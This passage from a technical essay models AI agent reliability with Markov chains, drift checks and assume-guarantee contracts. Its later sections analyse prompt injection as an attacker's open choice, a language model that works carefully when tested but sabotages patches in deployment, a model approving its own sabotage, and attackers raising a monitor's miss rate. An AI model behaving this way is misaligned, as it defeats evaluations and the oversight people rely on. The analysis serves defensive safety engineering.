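which is Laplace smoothing with two outcomes. The reward is 5 + 15κ · r^0.88, where κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's hidden state, 0.75 if it suits it partly and 0.5 if it doesn't. In an example scenario, explanations in paragraph form go from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57. Their reward for a well-matched reader falls from 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a numbered list.

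In the published model, the choice of tone affects neither the reader's state nor the rewards for format and detail. The problem therefore splits into three separate choices, each requiring only a comparison of a few averages. A model checker would become useful if the model included effects over time, such as a long explanation tiring the reader before the next one.

Vázquez and colleagues surveyed 32 people, who each rated an explanation, stated their preferences and then rated a second explanation based on those preferences. For a construction project, 40 of the 96 ratings rose, 26 stayed the same and 30 fell. For a farming project, 45 rose and 23 fell. Among the four finance and management experts, more ratings fell than rose in both cases. The second explanation used preferences that participants had stated, so the survey mainly tests whether personalisation helps and provides little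 evidence on whether the decision model can infer preferences by itself.

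## Whether the model matches the deployed agent

All the methods so far take the states as given and assume that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. Confidence intervals account for sampling error in the probabilities, but they do not widen when either assumption is false.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

A language model's output depends on its whole context, so two runs in the same abstract state can continue differently, often because their tasks differ. Suppose an agent has three attempts at each task. It succeeds with probability 0.9 per attempt on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the other half, and nobody records which tasks are which. Within three attempts, it solves 99.9% of the easy tasks and 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall.

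A model with one success probability per attempt gives the wrong answer, whichever attempts the team uses to estimate it:

| Model | success within 3 attempts | within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| one probability, from first attempts (0.50) | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| one probability, from all attempts (0.33) | 70% | 98% |
| one probability for each attempt (0.50, 0.18, 0.11) | 63.5% | no prediction |
| separate probabilities for easy and hard tasks | 63.5% | 83% |

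The estimate from all attempts is lower because most attempts are on hard tasks, which average 2.71 attempts each, compared with 1.11 for easy tasks. More data would make either estimate, 0.50 or 0.33, more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

The third model adds the number of attempts left to the state. After one failure, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. This model correctly predicts that 63.5% of tasks are solved, but its probabilities depend on the mix of tasks. If 80% of new tasks are hard, the true share of solved tasks falls to 41.7%, while the model still predicts 63.5%. If the state includes difficulty instead, the team only has to change the starting shares of easy and hard tasks.

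The team can't observe difficulty directly, but it can look for a substitute, such as the number of files a bug report mentions or the results of earlier runs on the same task. Without a good substitute, difficulty becomes a hidden variable in a partially observable model. The scaffold can still use failures as evidence of difficulty. For example, it can hand a task to a person after the first failure, because the next attempt has only an 18% chance of success.

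### TraceToChain's two tests of fit

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduces TraceToChain, a method that fits a Markov chain to an agent's traces and then requires the chain to pass two tests.

The success-time test compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs only with the distribution the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The chain fails if identical distributions would produce a gap at least this large no more than 5% of the time.

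The order test asks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is already known. It fits a second chain whose probabilities depend on the last two states and computes

ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free probabilities. The chain with the longer memory always fits at least as well, so this formula, the difference in the Akaike information criterion, charges it for every extra probability. The original chain passes if the result is above zero.

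If either test fails, the paper advises against using the chain for predictions. The team should first split the data into more uniform groups, choose better features for the states or use a richer model.

For the mixed tasks, a chain with a single working state reproduces the overall success rate of 63.5%, but it predicts that 52% of the successes come on the first attempt, when the true share is 79%. The success-time test should detect this difference with a hundred runs. If the state includes the number of attempts left, the chain predicts the success times correctly, and the order test has nothing to compare because each working state has only one possible predecessor. This chain therefore passes both tests, even though it still mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

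*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried the tests on synthetic data. They accepted all 30 sets of 300 traces that came from a true Markov chain with five states. In another 15 sets, the next state depended on the state before the current one as well as the current one. The order test detected this in all 15 sets, while the success-time test detected it in none. ΔAIC was between −1,540 and −1,310, so the dependence was very strong, and the experiment doesn't show how well the order test detects weaker forms. The order test also looks back only one extra state, so it may miss the effect of a mistake ten steps earlier.

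For each of seven agent designs, the paper then generated 400 traces, fitted a chain to half of them and compared the chain's predictions with the other half. The predicted share of runs that succeed within d steps was off by at most 0.053 for any d up to 50, and the median of the designs' largest errors was 0.048. Chance alone could produce errors this large, since the 95% confidence margin for a curve estimated from 200 runs is about 0.096.

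But these traces were synthetic too, generated from Markov chains with some noise added to the features. The experiment therefore tests whether TraceToChain can recover a chain that exists. The paper does not test whether real agents behave like Markov chains. It leaves τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, for later work because the method first needs consistent features for every step of their traces. ProbGuard's accuracy guarantee also assumes that the real system is a Markov chain over the chosen states.

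### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each task more than once can reveal a hidden difference that both tests miss. Suppose k runs share a hidden condition ξ, such as the difficulty of the task, and are independent once ξ is known. Let p(ξ) be the probability of success under that condition and R its average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that

P(all k runs succeed) = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ R^k

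P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − E[(1 − p(ξ))^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k

For two or more runs, equality holds only if p(ξ) is the same under every condition. With the mixed tasks, two runs on the same task both succeed 54% of the time, compared with 40% for independent runs. At least one succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 87% for independent runs. A team that plans to run its agent several times and keep the best result would therefore overestimate its chance of success if it used the formula for independent runs.

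The paper suggests the gap in the first line as a simple check for hidden conditions, and this gap is large in real agents. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs, and in all of eight runs on 25% of the tasks. If each run independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 1.9% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but Khanal and colleagues also report systematic violations of independence in their own 23,392 runs of ten open models.

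### Errors that lead to more errors

Difficulty is fixed before a run starts, but the context changes with every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and at every turn it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but after 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors for even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B.

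Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of past mistakes from that of a long context by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the context contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The largest models without a reasoning phase were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors made them less accurate too. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

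Sinha and colleagues also read published annotations of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that a similar pattern occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These estimates depend on how they interpreted the annotations, and they did not run an experiment that removed the earlier errors.

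The remedy for a Markov model is to add a state variable, such as whether the context contains an uncorrected error. The scaffold often can't detect such errors during a run, but the team can label them in the logs afterwards.

The right variable may depend on the kind of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without a reasoning phase and gave it 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, add two integers and say whether it had already seen the record's code. The chance of a first error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its rate of addition errors did not clearly rise.

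The additional errors in the second half came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model did no worse than in the first half. The distance to the earlier record and the number of stored codes may therefore be better state variables than the step number, although the experiment can't separate their effects from that of context length.

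Serval then changed the counter in the model's own answer by 10. The model continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When each later message came after a reminder of the correct value, all 20 runs returned to that value within two steps. If the state recorded only "working on record 120", runs with the right counter and runs with the wrong one would be in the same state.

### Failure rates in long tasks

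If every step has the same chance of failure, the probability of completing a task falls geometrically with the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared this geometric curve with two alternatives in 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. As with the success-time test, the curve can fit the overall results well even when the failure rate changes during the run.

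In one task, the agent had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight steps but only 13% of runs with sixteen. If the failure rate per step were constant, it would have succeeded in about 76% of the sixteen-step runs.

One of Mittal's projections also shows how averages can mislead. The paper gives an average success rate of 0.61 per step and a projected success rate of 42% for eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The projection may be an average over separate curves, some of them close to 1. If so, the average step rate is a poor guide to success on long tasks.

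Shortening the context made the decline steeper in Mittal's tasks but helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. That task needs only the previous value, so dropping old messages removes errors without losing needed information. A team therefore can't assume that shortening the context restores the Markov property for its own tasks.

The same question arises for the "time horizon", a widely used measure of AI progress. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a person would need. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had found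 80% horizons that were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones. In 2026 Ord concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that in every ten minutes' worth of human work, the agent avoids a fatal mistake with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the other half. It then completes 50% of ten-minute tasks and 41% of twenty-minute ones. On the twenty-minute tasks, half of the runs fail in the first ten minutes' worth of work and only 18% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten, although the failure rate within each task is constant.

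Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. At a constant failure rate, two runs of a ten-minute task have the same total exposure to failure as one run of an equally difficult twenty-minute task. In the example, both runs of a ten-minute task succeed with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2, which is again 41%. In general, if the failure rate within a task grows in proportion to t^(k−1), then

P(two runs of length t both succeed) = P(one run of length 2^(1/k) · t succeeds)

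If k is above 1, the failure rate is rising, and if k is below 1, it is falling. This interpretation requires that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

Zhao applied the method to two public data sets from METR, the research group behind the time horizon. No model's 95% interval showed a falling failure rate. In the older data set, the intervals for all five of the strongest models showed a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer one, three of the five strong models with enough data showed a rising rate across batches, but none of ten did when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

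Even the clearer result could mean either that agents make more mistakes as they go on or that longer tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take suggests. Researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths to find out which. Meanwhile, a team can compare early and late steps in its own logs and, if they differ, add the stage of the task to the model's state. It should do this separately for each kind of work, because Khanal and colleagues found that the decline varied widely between them. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

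### Changes after deployment

A model that fits today's agent can be wrong next month. The scaffold can easily detect some changes by comparing the versions of the language model, the prompt and the tools before every run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, advise measuring all probabilities again when the language model changes, although the structure of the safety argument can stay the same.

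Pooling old and new data can hide such a change. Suppose the logs contain 200 attempts by the old model, 10 of which produced wrong patches, and 50 attempts by the new model, 8 of which did. The pooled rate is 7.2%, while the rate for the new model alone is 16%. The team should label every log entry with the versions in use and estimate the new probabilities from new entries only.

Other changes, such as a tool that starts to return longer outputs, may come without a new version number. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, Qwen3-8B's counter failed in all 20 runs, compared with none without the text. The model is small, but the result shows that irrelevant text can affect one part of an agent's work far more than another.

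A drift check compares new outcomes with the old probabilities. Suppose the coding agent's rejection rate on the fast route was 35%, and the team wants to know if it has risen to 50%. It can keep a ratio like the one in Wald's test:

1. Start at 1.
2. After a rejection, multiply by 0.50/0.35 = 1.43. After any other outcome, multiply by 0.50/0.65 = 0.77.
3. Raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20.

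If the rate is still 35%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. If it has been 50% from the start, the alarm comes after about 64 attempts on average. But the 35% is only an estimate. To show that the rate has left the 26–44% interval used in the interval model, the team has to replace 0.35 with 0.44, and detection then takes about 410 attempts. A change that stays inside the interval doesn't invalidate the computed bounds. If the team watches six probabilities, it can raise the threshold from 20 to 120 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

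If the change happens late, the ratio may already be close to zero and take a long time to rise again. The CUSUM method avoids this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this makes false alarms inevitable eventually. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 attempts apart, and the method detects a jump from 35% to 50% within about 150 attempts on average.

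Unlike rejections, wrong patches that the reviewer accepts are not visible immediately. If an update made the reviewer more lenient, the rejection rate would fall while more wrong patches got through. A random sample of accepted patches therefore needs an independent check soon after acceptance.

An alarm doesn't show whether the agent or its tasks have changed. To find out, the team can regularly run the agent on a fixed set of tasks. If those results are stable, the incoming tasks have probably changed. The team can then adjust the shares of known task types, as in the example with 80% hard tasks, and collect new data only for unfamiliar types. If the results on the fixed set have changed, the team has to estimate the transition probabilities again.

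### Attackers as an open choice

Drift checks are based on the assumption that the world changes independently of the model, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the agent does badly. In a prompt injection, for instance, somebody hides instructions for the language model in a web page or message that the agent will read. Frequencies measured on ordinary inputs don't show how often this works. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which leading models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when the requests were disguised.

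We can represent the attacker by making the input an open choice. Suppose the refund team tests its agent with injected messages and finds these chances of a forbidden payment per call:

| Prompt | ordinary message | injected message |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 1% | 20% |
| careful | 0.2% | 5% |

The figures for injected messages are invented. The chance of a repeat call stays at 0.25 for the plain prompt and 0.40 for the careful one. If the agent always uses the plain prompt, the maximum probability of a forbidden payment in a run is 0.20/0.75, or 26.7%, compared with 1.33% for ordinary messages.

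If the prompt is also an open choice, an ordinary MDP gives only a range from 0.33% to 26.7%, because a single policy settles both choices. In a stochastic game, the team minimises the probability and the attacker maximises it. Injected messages are worse for both prompts, so the equation is

x = min(0.20 + 0.25x, 0.05 + 0.40x)

With the careful prompt, the solution is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%. Value iteration works here too, taking the minimum where the team chooses and the maximum where the attacker chooses.

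This bound covers only the attacks that the team has measured. If a new kind of message could make any output possible, the maximum rises to 100%. Allowing the attacker more freedom in the model makes the bound safer but less informative. Facts about the scaffold can tighten the bound. For example, if untrusted text can reach only the first call, the maximum with the plain prompt falls from 26.7% to 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.0133, or 20.3%.

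If the team instead assumed that one customer in 1,000 attacks, the average share of forbidden payments would rise only from 1.33% to 1.36%. However, the past frequency of attacks is a poor basis for a guarantee, because others may copy an attack once it works.

### A model that acts differently when tested

The language model could also behave strategically, for instance by working carefully when it recognises a test and differently in deployment. More test runs would not reveal this, because they measure only its behaviour in tests.

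An open choice can cover such a model, but only for the decisions left open. In the coding model, the route is open, so the maximum of 7.4% wrong patches holds even if the language model picks routes to cause harm. But the quality of the patches is still based on measured probabilities. To cover deliberate sabotage, the modeller has to make the choice between a right and a wrong patch open too, and leave only the reviewer's decision to chance.

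If the reviewer approves a wrong patch with probability 0.25 and the language model writes a wrong one every time, the probability that one gets through in three attempts is

1 − 0.75³ = 57.8%

With two independent reviews per attempt, as on the careful route, the probability is 1 − 0.9375³, or 17.6%. The corresponding figures for honest work were 7.4% and 1.8%.

Even these larger numbers depend on the reviewer's error rate of 0.25, which comes from honest mistakes. Deliberately hidden errors may be harder to find, so the team would have to measure the rate on planted errors. If the same language model writes and reviews the patches, it could approve its own sabotage, and the bound rises to 100%.

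### Estimates with stated conditions

The usual defence of a probability with so many conditions is that it remains useful if the team states the conditions and checks them during use. Bensalem and colleagues develop this idea with assume-guarantee contracts, each of which pairs an assumption A with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability whenever A is true.

For a fitted chain, A says that the run belongs to the conditions under which the team measured the probabilities. If a monitor hands every run that it recognises as an exception to a person, then

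P(failure) ≤ P(A and failure) + P(A is false and the monitor misses it)

Suppose 10% of bugs fall outside the coding agent's conditions and the monitor misses 12% of those. With the fast route's point estimate of 7.36%, at most 0.9 × 7.36% + 0.1 × 12%, or 7.8%, of all tasks end in a wrong patch. If attackers raise the monitor's miss rate to 71%, this limit rises to 13.7%, so the monitor needs testing against attacks as much as the agent does.

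For the coding agent, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition | check during use | response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| same language model, prompt and tools | compare versions before each run | measure the probabilities again |
| same mix of bugs | compare repositories and bug types with the logs | adjust the shares or test new types |
| probabilities within their intervals | drift check for each transition | hand over runs until the model is refitted |
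| no untrusted text in the context | record the source of each text | use the bound for an attacker |

Bensalem and colleagues divide the assumptions among three layers, with a care-home robot as their example. A user layer checks the plan against instructions and policies before anything happens. An operational layer checks whether the current surroundings are among those for which the robot is approved. A functional layer limits its movements. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, all three do so with probability at least

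0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This holds even if the failures are correlated, as they may be when several layers use the same language model. If the team also knows the probability that each layer works after the earlier ones have approved a plan, it can multiply these conditional probabilities. With the paper's figures, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

The paper also adds the probabilities of two layers failing together to get 0.830, which it calls a lower bound. This sum is an upper bound because it ignores the chance that all three layers fail at once, and the paper's own exact calculation gives 0.826. That exact value should also equal the 0.857, so the illustrative figures can't all describe the same robot. The lower bound of 0.77 is unaffected.

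This position paper has no experiment and lists several unsolved problems. One is that the steps within a trace depend on each other, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply. Counting whole runs avoids this problem if the runs are independent. Another is that a small violation of an assumption voids the whole guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires a measure of distance between behaviours. Such a measure exists for transition probabilities, and Su and Rosenblum's condition number is based on it, but none exists yet for the meaning of texts and plans.

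Some conditions can't be monitored. The scaffold can check which version of the language model is running, but not whether that model behaves as it did in the tests. If a safety claim depends on that behavior staying the same, the team needs the bound for a strategic model or a gate in the scaffold that blocks the forbidden action whatever the model writes.
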